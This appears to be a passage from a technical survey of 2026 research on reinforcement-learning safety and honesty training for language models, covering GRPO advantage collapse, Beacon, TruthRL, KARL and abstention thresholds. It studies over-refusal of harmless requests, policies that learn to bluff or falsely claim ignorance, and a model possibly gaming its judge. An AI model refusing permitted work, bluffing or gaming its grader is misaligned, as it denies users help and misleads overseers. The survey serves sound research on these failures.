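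In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured collapse in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In a preliminary study with harmful prompts and 0/1 safety rewards, all eight responses were unsafe in half of the groups. If every prompt were equally difficult, $p$ would be about 8%. More likely, the models nearly always complied with some prompts and often refused others.

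The table shows results for four models before safety training, after GRPO, and after Beacon, the paper's remedy. The harmful-response rates are averages over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The refusal rates come from XSTest, whose harmless prompts look dangerous.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, GRPO | Harmful, Beacon | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, GRPO | Over-refusal, Beacon |
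|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% | 13.0% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

All the XSTest rates are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests that the test used 250 prompts. If so, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B went from refusing one harmless prompt to refusing 64, an increase far too large to be chance. Its average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks also fell, from 67.7% to 63.3%.

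Over-refusal rose most where GRPO reduced harmful responses most. We would expect the opposite if advantage collapse caused over-refusal, since a model that gets no signal shouldn't learn to refuse anything. Collapse also can't explain why Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. Zero advantages don't push the policy in any direction, so something else in the training must have changed it.

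### More varied unsafe answers

One candidate is the entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more responses. Chen and colleagues found that unsafe responses to difficult harmful prompts remained common and became more varied in meaning as training went on, which they call "unsafe diversification".

When every advantage is zero, only the drift penalty and the entropy bonus still act on the policy. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty and $\eta$ the strength of the bonus. Among responses with equal rewards, the best policy is then

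$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}$$

The paper sets both strengths to 1, so the exponent is 1/2. If the starting model gives one unsafe answer with probability 90% and another with 10%, the formula changes these to 75% and 25%. Without the bonus, the exponent is 1 and the policy keeps the starting model's probabilities.

The proof assumes that the policy can reach only unsafe responses. If the starting model gives one unsafe answer 99% of the time and a refusal 1% of the time, the refusal's probability rises to 9% under the same formula. An entropy bonus can therefore help the policy find refusals, though it helps much less when the unsafe probability is already spread over many answers.

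Chen and colleagues didn't vary either strength, so they derived the link between the bonus and the growing variety but didn't test it experimentally. Their bonus is also unusually strong. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use 0.001 for the penalty and for most of the bonus. The ratio between the two is the same, but at a strength of 1 the bonus is much larger relative to the rewards. Variety could also grow without a bonus, because a penalty on one unsafe answer shifts some of its probability to other unsafe answers.

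### How refusals spread to harmless requests

A reward that measures only safety can't teach a policy to stop refusing harmless requests. Suppose the policy gives four answers and four refusals to the question about the frozen process. All eight are safe and earn a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. If the policy has learned from dangerous requests to refuse this one too, these advantages won't correct it, even though they are accurate, because the reward doesn't measure helpfulness.

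A graded safety score could make this worse. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one model with GRPO, using a guard model's estimate of the probability that a response was safe as a reward. They also rewarded correct formatting, but not helpfulness. If a guard model rated the four refusals 0.999 and the four answers 0.995, dividing by the standard deviation would give the refusals advantages of +1 and the answers −1. The policy would then learn to refuse because of a difference of 0.004. This follows from the formula, but the study didn't test it.

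Refusals can also spread in training that doesn't use advantage estimates. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to how similarly a network treats two prompts. Training it to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other, roughly in proportion to that similarity. The similarity between toxic prompts and prompts that only seem toxic was high throughout safety training, and the probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

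Over-refusal doesn't require an error in the advantage, since supervised training can also cause it. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, a method that trains directly on fixed refusals raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on XSTest from 0.4% to 37.6%, a larger increase than GRPO caused in any of the four models.

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked over-refusal during reinforcement learning. Reward and over-refusal both rose quickly in the first 40 steps. Between steps 40 and 100, over-refusal kept rising even though reward was already near its maximum. After that, the policy-gradient signal faded, as we'd expect when nearly every response earns full reward. They attribute the refusals to shortcuts in which the model first associates refusing with the formatting around a prompt, and then with words such as "exploit". Their remedy, which includes rewarding helpful answers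 to harmless prompts that contain the same sensitive words, reduced over-refusal by more than 58%.

### What Beacon changes

Beacon makes four changes to GRPO:

- Filtering sorts the eight responses by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest and so on inwards, and keeps the three pairs with the largest gaps.
- Safe references add supervised training on a written safe response to each harmful prompt, including its reasoning.
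- Separate rewards use a learned reward model's scores for safety, utility and honesty. A response to a harmful prompt earns its safety score. A response to a harmless prompt earns either its safety score or the average of all three, whichever is lower.
- Anchoring adds a second drift penalty on harmless prompts only.

For example, suppose a refusal of a harmless question scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.5 for honesty, while an answer scores 0.8 on all three. The refusal would get the higher reward if only safety counted, but Beacon's reward is 0.5 for the refusal and 0.8 for the answer.

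The safe references come from ThinkSafe, which changes the prompt to obtain the missing safe responses. Lee and colleagues tell a frozen copy of the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. They discard any responses that a guard model rates unsafe, then train the original model on the rest without the added instruction. They also tried sampling without the instruction and keeping only prompts for which all five responses were safe. If each response is safe with probability $p$, a prompt is kept with probability $p^5$, so this method discards nearly all the prompts on which the model needs training. Safety error, the average of the three harmful-response rates and the XSTest refusal rate, was 21.3% for Qwen3-8B with this method and 4.5% with ThinkSafe.

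### Which changes made the difference

The table combines Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, which started with a safety error of 19.57%.

| Training method | Safety error | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.52% | 2.0% |
| ThinkSafe (supervised only) | 4.50% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with filtering | 5.16% | 10.2% |
| GRPO with filtering and safe references | 2.36% | 14.4% |
| Beacon without filtering | 5.42% | 1.4% |
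| Beacon without safe references | 4.68% | 1.6% |
| Beacon without separate rewards | 2.04% | 7.8% |
| Beacon without anchoring | 2.25% | 6.6% |
| Beacon | 1.88% | 1.2% |

The safety errors aren't all comparable, so small differences in that column mean little. Beacon's 1.88% includes over-refusal, but the figure of 2.36% can't, because an over-refusal rate of 14.4% would alone add 3.6 points to an average of four benchmarks.

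Supervised examples can account for most of the improvement in safety. ThinkSafe alone achieves a 15.1-point reduction without using any advantages, compared with 17.7 points for Beacon. But Beacon without safe references does almost as well as ThinkSafe, so supervised examples aren't the only way to achieve an improvement of about that size.

Why filtering appears to help so much is harder to explain. It can't restore a signal to a tied group, because every advantage is zero whichever responses remain. In a group with one safe response, it drops two of the seven unsafe ones, which changes the size of the update but not its expected direction. That seems too small a change to explain a fall from 15.52% to 5.16%, and the two runs may have differed in other ways, such as the reward.

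When every response is unsafe and earns the same reward, only the safe references guide the policy's update, and they do so without using the advantage. Graded rewards rarely tie exactly, but Chen and colleagues point out that they can give a positive advantage to the least bad of eight unsafe responses.

The improvement in over-refusal came instead from separate rewards and anchoring. Adding filtering and safe references to GRPO coincided with a rise in over-refusal from 2.0% to 14.4%. Separate rewards and anchoring each roughly halved that rate, and together they lowered it to 1.2%. A stronger safety signal thus made the model refuse more harmless requests until training also rewarded helpful answers.

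General fixes for collapse didn't help. Three GRPO variants had slightly higher safety errors than GRPO itself: GDPO, which normalises each reward separately (16.10%), NGRPO (16.09%) and MDP-GRPO (16.54%). Some fixes of this kind add an imaginary response to the group. An imaginary safe response would give eight unsafe ones negative advantages, but if the policy usually wrote unsafe answers, most of the probability those eight lost would go to other unsafe answers. Supervised training followed by GRPO had an error of 12.49%, still much higher than that of ThinkSafe alone.

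These comparisons don't seem to depend on the guard model that judged the responses. GRPO's safety error was 16.45% according to GPT-6 and 16.78% according to human annotators, while Beacon's was 2.10% and 1.94%.

### Separate advantages for reasoning and answers

Kim and Kumar provide more direct evidence that the way training assigns advantages affects the balance between safety and over-refusal. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning and then answer safely. On harmful prompts, they used a moderation model to reward harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap, and answers free of such content. On harmless prompts, which they included to stop the policy from refusing everything, a learned reward model and a judge model scored helpfulness.

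One version added the reasoning and answer rewards together and gave every token the same advantage. Answers soon became safe, so the remaining reward differences within a group came mainly from the reasoning. Training kept making the reasoning more harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

The final version, SEAR, computes one advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens. It updates the policy only on responses with a non-zero answer advantage, so the reasoning reward can't change the policy on its own when the answers tie. Kim and Kumar combined resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests into one score from 0 to 1. SEAR scored 0.930, the version with summed rewards 0.910, and ordinary training on answer safety 0.892. All three used the same prompts and averaged the weights of four runs. The 0.020 gap between the first two is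 small and may partly reflect the skipping of ties.

### Length division and short refusals

GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so a rewarded refusal of 20 tokens gets 20 times as much credit per token as an equally rewarded answer of 400 tokens. The division also strengthens penalties on short refusals, so it doesn't necessarily teach the policy to refuse.

Suppose the first token decides whether the policy refuses, with probability $q$, or answers. Let the two kinds of response have lengths $L_R$ and $L_A$ and average advantages $A_R$ and $A_A$. The expected update to the log-odds of refusing is

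$$q(1-q)\left(\frac{A_R}{L_R}-\frac{A_A}{L_A}\right)$$

Advantages average to zero within a group, so $A_R$ and $A_A$ have opposite signs, and the whole expression has the same sign as $A_R$. If refusals score lower than answers, the policy learns to answer, regardless of response length.

The division can favour refusals when the policy has more than one good option. Suppose the policy responds to a borderline request with a 20-token refusal, a safe 400-token answer or an unsafe 400-token answer, each a third of the time. The refusal and the safe answer get a reward of 1, and the unsafe answer gets 0. The last two columns show the expected update to the logit of each response's first token, the number that determines that token's probability.

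| Response | Advantage | Update without division | Update with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.71 | +0.24 | +0.0081 |
| Careful answer | +0.71 | +0.24 | −0.0031 |
| Unsafe answer | −1.41 | −0.47 | −0.0049 |

With the division, the careful answer becomes less likely even though it earned full reward. A policy trained this way could learn to refuse borderline requests and might then refuse similar harmless ones.

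*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* derives a similar result for two equally rewarded responses, where the opening token of the shorter one usually gets stronger reinforcement. The paper disputes the usual account of length bias because a longer response has more tokens contributing to the total. That holds for the whole response, but the opening token receives only its own share. The paper's experiments use mathematics and science questions, not requests that a model might refuse.

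Some evidence supports the assumptions behind the refusal example. Lee and colleagues found that responses to harmless prompts were longer on average than refusals of harmful ones. But both kinds of response include reasoning, so the ratio of their lengths may be far smaller than 20. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) examined 998 refusals, 96.3% of which received the safest possible score. One training method produced much longer refusals than training on a fixed refusal, but the average harm score was the same. A safety judge may therefore often give short and long refusals the same score, and dividing by length would then favour the short ones.

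Fewer papers have measured the division's effect. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct or only incorrect responses, and its conclusions stayed the same after it removed the length bias. It tested reasoning, not refusals. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), RLHF with GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper attributes this to the policy exploiting a reward that favoured length, so such a reward can outweigh any push towards short responses.

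None of these studies compares refusal rates with and without the division, so its effect on refusals remains an inference. The division can't fully explain over-refusal in Chen and colleagues' models, because they used the same division for all four and over-refusal under GRPO ranged from 0.8% to 25.6%.

### Critics that underrate unfinished text

In PPO, a critic that underrates unfinished text can favour refusals even when they score lower. Suppose its predictions are too low by $d$ until the response ends. By the error formula for GAE, an opening token that leads through $m$ more unfinished states receives a false advantage of $-d(1-\lambda^m)$. The false preference for a refusal over an answer is therefore

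$$d\,(\lambda^{m_R}-\lambda^{m_A})$$

where $m_R$ and $m_A$ are the numbers of unfinished states ahead. At λ = 0.95, with 10 states for the refusal and 200 for the answer, this is about $0.6d$. If $d$ is 1, the policy learns to refuse unless the answer scores at least 0.6 higher. At λ = 1 the preference disappears.

In a reasoning model, this bias would act mainly where the reasoning ends and the response begins, because at the start of a long reasoning trace both endings are so far away that $\lambda^{m_R}$ and $\lambda^{m_A}$ are close to zero.

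The closest measurement comes from Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiment, in which PPO produced short responses, but the experiment measured neither the critic's errors nor refusals. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* also concludes that PPO with λ below 1 favours short responses when the reward is positive. Its derivation averages the loss over the response's tokens, so the effect again comes from dividing by length and doesn't require a biased critic.

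The critic's effect on refusals is therefore also an inference. Developers could test it by training on the same prompts and rewards, once with λ = 0.95 and once with λ = 1, then comparing refusal rates on XSTest. They would also need to compare the critic's predictions after "Sorry" with the rewards of sampled continuations, because changing λ affects the variance of the advantages as well as their bias.

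## Saying "I don't know"

Unlike refusing, which should depend mainly on the request, abstaining by answering "I don't know" should depend on how likely the model is to be right, and training changes that likelihood. Even an exact advantage reflects only the current policy, so it can favour abstaining on a question the policy would soon have learned to answer.

All experiments in this section use tasks where a program or a judge model can check the response. None of the methods discussed here learns from a preference-trained reward model.

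### Giving abstention its own reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained language models on factual questions with GRPO. They first tried a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If a group contains only a wrong answer and an abstention, both score −1 and both advantages are zero. If it also contains a correct answer, the other two get the same negative advantage. Abstaining therefore never gets a positive advantage and sometimes gets a negative one, and the policy almost stopped abstaining.

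TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, the mean reward is now −0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. The table shows average results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four sets of questions, answered without looking anything up.

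| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| Right/wrong reward | 36.7% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |

The three-level reward turned most of the wrong answers into abstentions with almost no loss of correct ones. The model did even better when it could read retrieved documents. On the CRAG benchmark, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

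Wei and colleagues' main measure, "truthfulness", is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average three-level reward, so a higher score shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the penalty for a wrong answer should be the same size as the reward for a correct one.

They also followed two kinds of group during training. Abstention became more common in groups that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. They say that groups of the second kind penalise abstention, but this isn't always true. With $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers among $G$ responses, an abstention's advantage before the division is

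$$0-\bar R=\frac{n_w-n_c}{G}$$

The advantage of an abstention is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In a group of one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is +0.625.

### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *KARL* that the three-level reward can teach a model to abstain far too much. They sampled groups of responses from two untrained models. Most of the groups that mixed abstentions with answers contained no correct answers.

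Suppose such a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Any reward for abstaining above the reward for a wrong answer gives the same advantages in this group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Gao and colleagues argue that these groups create a "structural bias" that pushes the policy into an "abstention trap" before it has explored correct answers. Once every response is an abstention, every advantage is zero and learning stops.

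The table gives their results for the same Llama model on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. The last column is the average three-level reward, calculated from the other columns.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 |
| Right/wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +0.13 |
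| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +0.23 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +0.26 |

The three-level run in the table didn't collapse completely. In a separate comparison of three batch sizes, accuracy fell early in training at every size, and at the smallest, 64, the policy soon abstained on everything. The reward was the same each time, so noise in the updates probably affects whether the policy collapses completely.

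### Whether the estimate or the objective is responsible

The advantage of +1.7 is not in itself an estimation error. If the policy never answers a question correctly and abstains a quarter of the time, the value of the prompt is −0.75. An exact critic would then give an abstention an advantage of +0.75, which is also what GRPO computes before dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

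A question that the policy usually gets right can, by bad luck, produce a group with no correct answers, but other groups compensate. Swapping the correct and wrong answers in any group flips the sign of the abstentions' advantages and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Of the original and swapped groups, the one with more wrong answers is more likely if the policy's accuracy $p$ on the question is below one half, and less likely if $p$ is above one half. On any single question, the expected update therefore makes abstention more likely exactly when $p<\tfrac12$, for every group size, with or without dividing by the standard deviation.

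The reward also favours this. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining is better when $p$ is below one half. The untrained Llama model was right on only 41% of the NaturalQuestions it answered, so abstaining on everything would have raised its average reward from −0.17 to 0.

Dividing by the standard deviation can still shift the balance between questions. Suppose one group has seven wrong answers and an abstention, and another has five correct answers, two wrong ones and an abstention. Without the division, the abstentions get advantages of +0.88 and −0.38. With it, they get +2.65 and −0.44, so the push towards abstaining in the first group goes from about twice as strong as the push against it in the second to about six times as strong. The division magnifies the push against abstaining just as much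 in groups where every answer is correct. The net effect depends on whether the model is more often consistently wrong or consistently right, and the groups that Gao and colleagues sampled suggest that it was more often consistently wrong. They don't report a run without the division, so the size of this effect wasn't measured.

The objective explains the early push toward abstaining, but not a total collapse. A policy that always abstains has an average reward of 0, while the one trained on the right/wrong reward would score +0.13. KARL's policy also scores slightly higher on the three-level reward than the policy trained on that reward directly. So for Llama, three-level training did not reach the highest reward its own objective allowed. The advantages were accurate for the policy at the time, but following them removed the attempts it could have learned from.

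The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gives a different result. It started at 23.0% correct and 44.5% wrong. Three-level training left it with 11.9% correct, 83.0% abstained and 5.1% wrong, for an average reward of +0.07. KARL gave 26.3% correct and 24.2% wrong, for an average of only +0.02. KARL does much better on Gao and colleagues' own reliability score, which penalises frequent abstention, but the model with three-level training earns more of the reward it was trained on. Calling its low accuracy a trap is therefore mostly an objection to that reward.

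The argument that Llama missed a better policy also relies on the large gain from the right/wrong reward, 17.6 points. Wei and colleagues gained only 3.5 points from such a reward on the same benchmark, going from 43.9% to 47.4%, which is below the break-even point of one half. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gained 2.4 to 5.9 points across three models and three datasets. They used different judge models for training and for grading the test answers. Gao and colleagues used one judge for both, so their policy may have learned to write wrong answers that this judge marks correct. But Gao and colleagues also trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, which could have produced a real gain.

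A model can learn to abstain too much even when its training uses no advantage estimates. Gao and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, a supervised method that relabels uncertain training examples with "I don't know". After R-Tuning, the Llama model answered 24.8% of NaturalQuestions correctly and abstained on 56.8%, both worse than with the three-level reward.

### KARL's two stages

KARL changes both the reward and the order of training. If at least one response in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1 and all other responses, including abstentions, earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. Because each response's reward depends on the rest of the group, the proof that the group mean is a harmless baseline no longer applies.

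This reward changes only the groups that contain a correct answer, where abstaining is now as bad as being wrong. It doesn't change the groups that Gao and colleagues blame. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention still gets about +1.7 after the division.

That lowers the accuracy at which answering becomes the better choice. If the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, an abstention earns +1 only when all seven are wrong. At an accuracy of 20%, this happens 21% of the time, about as often as an attempt succeeds, so the break-even point is near 20% instead of 50%. But as more of the other responses abstain, fewer attempts can show that the question is answerable, and the break-even point rises again, reaching 50% when only one other response attempts an answer.

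The first stage of training protects against this. Half the questions use a right/wrong reward of 1 or 0, under which a group of abstentions and wrong answers has no effect, and the other half use KARL's reward. The second stage uses KARL's reward on every question, to turn the remaining errors into abstentions. Gao and colleagues varied the first stage on NaturalQuestions:

| Share of first-stage questions with the right/wrong reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
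|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |

KARL's reward alone gives results close to those of the three-level reward, so most of the improvement comes from the first stage. The last row shows the opposite problem, where a policy that has completely stopped abstaining never samples an abstention for the second stage to reinforce.

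The second stage also reversed much of the accuracy gain from the first. After the first stage alone, the model answered 50.6% of questions correctly and 31.4% incorrectly. The second stage nearly halved the errors but lowered the share of correct answers by about 8 percentage points.

### A race between accuracy and abstention

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict when a policy will give up trying. The policy chooses between a response that always pays $b$ and an attempt that pays $r$ if it succeeds, which happens with probability $p$. In every group that contains both, the average advantage favours attempting if

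$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

They trained with GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation.

The abstention reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-w$ for a wrong answer. Adding $w$ to every score doesn't change the advantages, and it puts the reward in the form above, with $b=w$ for abstaining and $r=1+w$ for a correct answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $w/(1+w)$. TruthRL's reward has $w=1$, so its threshold is one half.

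A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right on 70.1% of the grade-school mathematics problems it attempted. The predicted threshold for the penalty is therefore $0.701/0.299$, or 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at penalties on both sides of it:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
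| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93 for wrong answers, the model had to be right about 75% of the time for answering to earn more reward on average than saying "I don't know". The untrained model was less accurate than that, but its accuracy on the problems it attempted passed 75% within 40 steps, and it kept answering. With a penalty of 9.38, it needed about 90% accuracy, but reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other before it stopped attempting problems.

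In both of those runs, the model abstained even on the problems that it had solved in all eight samples before training. Answering only those problems would have earned more reward than abstaining on everything, so total abstention wasn't the best policy. The likely cause is that all problems share the network's weights, so an update that makes "I don't know" more likely on hard problems also makes it more likely on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation couldn't have caused it, because these runs didn't do that. This is the clearest evidence that a policy can fall into an abstention trap without a biased advantage estimate.

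### What happens when attempts can't improve

Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles to test whether improvement decides the close cases. A 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. It received a reward of $b$ for claiming that the statement follows, even without a valid proof, and $r$ for a valid demonstration that it doesn't. The guaranteed reward goes to an unsupported claim, so a policy that stops trying is bluffing, whereas in the abstention runs it falsely claims ignorance.

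One experiment compared two reward schemes that gave the same average reward at the start. The first used a checker to reward only valid demonstrations. The second rewarded each attempted demonstration at random, with a probability fixed at the model's initial success rate of 77%. Better attempts received more reward on average only under the first scheme.

With $pr/b=0.95$, slightly below the threshold, all four runs with the checker first became less honest and then recovered. After 160 steps they gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the statement doesn't follow. Their success rate had risen to 86% or 87%, which put $pr/b$ above 1. All four lottery runs collapsed, giving the honest verdict on 1% or less of these puzzles. Across nine such pairs below the threshold, including some on harder puzzles, five runs with the checker stayed honest, two had no clear outcome and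 two collapsed, while every lottery run collapsed.

Bottman and Oblomkov didn't run a lottery for abstention, and only one abstention run that started below the threshold succeeded. The comparison still supports the view that KARL's first stage gains time. If accuracy rises past the break-even point while attempts are still common, the policy keeps answering.

Even above the threshold, a policy may first move the wrong way. On puzzles where the statement does follow, training rewards the same claim that is a bluff elsewhere, and this spreads to the other puzzles. The full condition for an update to increase honesty is

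$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

where $\tilde p$ is the success rate on the puzzles where the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the pull from the puzzles where the claim is true. As the model learns those puzzles, their pull fades. At $pr/b$ of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% at the first evaluations, then rose to between 94% and 98%.

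The dip was deeper when models had to judge whether a computer program contained a bug. At $pr/b=1.25$, one model went from detecting 66% of buggy programs to none, and had recovered to only 39% after 100 steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, the model detected 92% after 10 steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy.

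The mathematics problems all had answers, so the abstention runs had no second group of this kind. A set of factual questions does have one, because it includes many that the model can't answer and should abstain on. Learning to abstain on those could cause a similar dip in accuracy on questions that the model knows. This would fit the early fall that Gao and colleagues observed, but neither paper tested it.

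Bottman and Oblomkov's remedy resembles KARL's. They reward attempts generously at first, then lower the reward once the model's success rate has improved enough that $pr/b>1$ holds at the lower reward. On the harder puzzles, three runs that began this way never fell below 67% honest, while three that trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. For abstention, the same schedule would start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as accuracy improves. KARL failed when its first stage used only right/wrong rewards, which suggests that the penalty shouldn't start so low that the model stops abstaining altogether.

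### How the division moves the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov also calculated what would happen on the logic puzzles if training divided by the standard deviation. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 puzzles and calculated the expected update for groups of eight. Without the division, the update changes direction at $pr/b=0.97$ if the model bluffs as often as it did in these samples, and at 1.00 if it bluffs equally often on every puzzle. With the division, it changes direction at $r=b$, which for this model means $pr/b=0.77$. They didn't test this prediction by training a model with the division.

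The shift comes from groups in which every attempt succeeds. Suppose $b=0.60$ and $r=0.63$, and two groups each contain four bluffs and four attempts. All four attempts succeed in the first group, but only two succeed in the second.

| Group | Bluff's advantage without division | Bluff's advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts succeed | −0.015 | −1 |
| Half the attempts succeed | +0.14 | +0.54 |

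Without the division, the second group has more influence, so the policy learns to bluff. Dividing gives the first group more influence, and the policy learns to attempt a demonstration even though bluffing earns a higher average reward across the two puzzles.

When the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-w$ for a wrong answer, dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can erase the effect of the penalty developers chose. If seven of eight responses abstain and one attempts an answer, that answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of $w$. Answering is then favoured if the policy is right more than half the time. Bottman and Oblomkov credit this result to Che and colleagues.

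With a penalty of 9.38 for wrong answers, developers want the model to answer only if it is at least 90% sure, but once abstentions are common, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards lowers that threshold to 50%. With a penalty of 0.25, they want it to answer whenever it is more than 20% sure, and the division raises the threshold to 50%. The advantage estimate is wrong in both cases because the update no longer follows the reward. TruthRL's reward avoids this error on any single question because its threshold is already 50%.

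### Methods that adjust the advantage

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, leave the three-level reward alone and change the advantage of abstentions after the division:

$$\hat A_{\text{abstain}}\leftarrow \hat A_{\text{abstain}}+s\,(1-2\hat p)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers among the attempts in the group, and the strength $s$ is 1. The paper argues that a fixed reward for abstaining treats every question as equally difficult. An initial version put $1-2\hat p$ into the reward itself, but this also changed the group's mean and standard deviation and reduced the advantage of correct answers on hard questions. Its accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% for the ordinary three-level reward. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference could be due to chance.

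The adjustment keeps the break-even point at one half, where both $1-2\hat p$ and the incentive from the three-level reward change sign. It only strengthens that incentive. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention's advantage rises from 1.7 to 2.7. If early abstention is the danger, TIAR should make it worse. Pan and colleagues derive the term from the loss that abstaining avoids, but the comparison with answering already includes that loss, so their method counts it twice.

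Pan and colleagues' results are close to those of the three-level reward. They trained on 656 questions for 20 steps and tested on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with no known answer or a false premise. TIAR had the better abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would produce. At a strength of $s=0.3$, both accuracy and the abstention score collapsed, although strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 all worked. They conclude that a weak adjustment destabilises training, but a single bad run is at least as likely to be the cause.

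Zhang and colleagues tested UCPO and TruthRL, but not TIAR. UCPO is another method in which the credit for abstention changes. They measured how often a model's answers were wrong, and compared each method with alternatives that answered the same share of questions. Matching that share matters because a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

Their own method separates the two tasks by training the model for accuracy with a right/wrong reward, then withholding answers that score low on a separate confidence estimate. The table gives error rates averaged over three models and three datasets. In the last two columns, a small classifier estimates confidence from the model's internal activations.

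| Method tested | Its error rate | Untrained model with withheld answers | Accuracy-trained model with withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The two rows use different shares of answered questions, so TruthRL and UCPO can't be compared directly from them. But TruthRL beat the untrained model with answers withheld, and UCPO did not. On one dataset, Qwen3-8B trained with UCPO answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those answers wrong. So adapting the credit for abstention during training isn't enough to make a model abstain on the right questions.

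TruthRL's advantage over the untrained model came mainly from better answers. The untrained model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. Deciding when to abstain using a confidence estimate, based on how much the untrained model's sampled answers differ in meaning, worked equally well, at 84.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining. In theory, the model should then answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama on rare facts, the share fell from 45.5% with the highest reward for abstaining to 38.2% with the lowest, when it should have risen.

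Dividing by the standard deviation could be part of the reason. On questions where the policy mostly abstains, the division moves all three thresholds towards one half. Training with the same three rewards but without the division would test this. If the division is responsible, the share of questions answered in those runs should rise as the reward for abstaining falls.

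## Stated confidence

A policy that might be wrong can give a confidence level with its answer instead of abstaining. This number helps a user only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can ruin calibration, even when stating the true probability gives the highest average reward.

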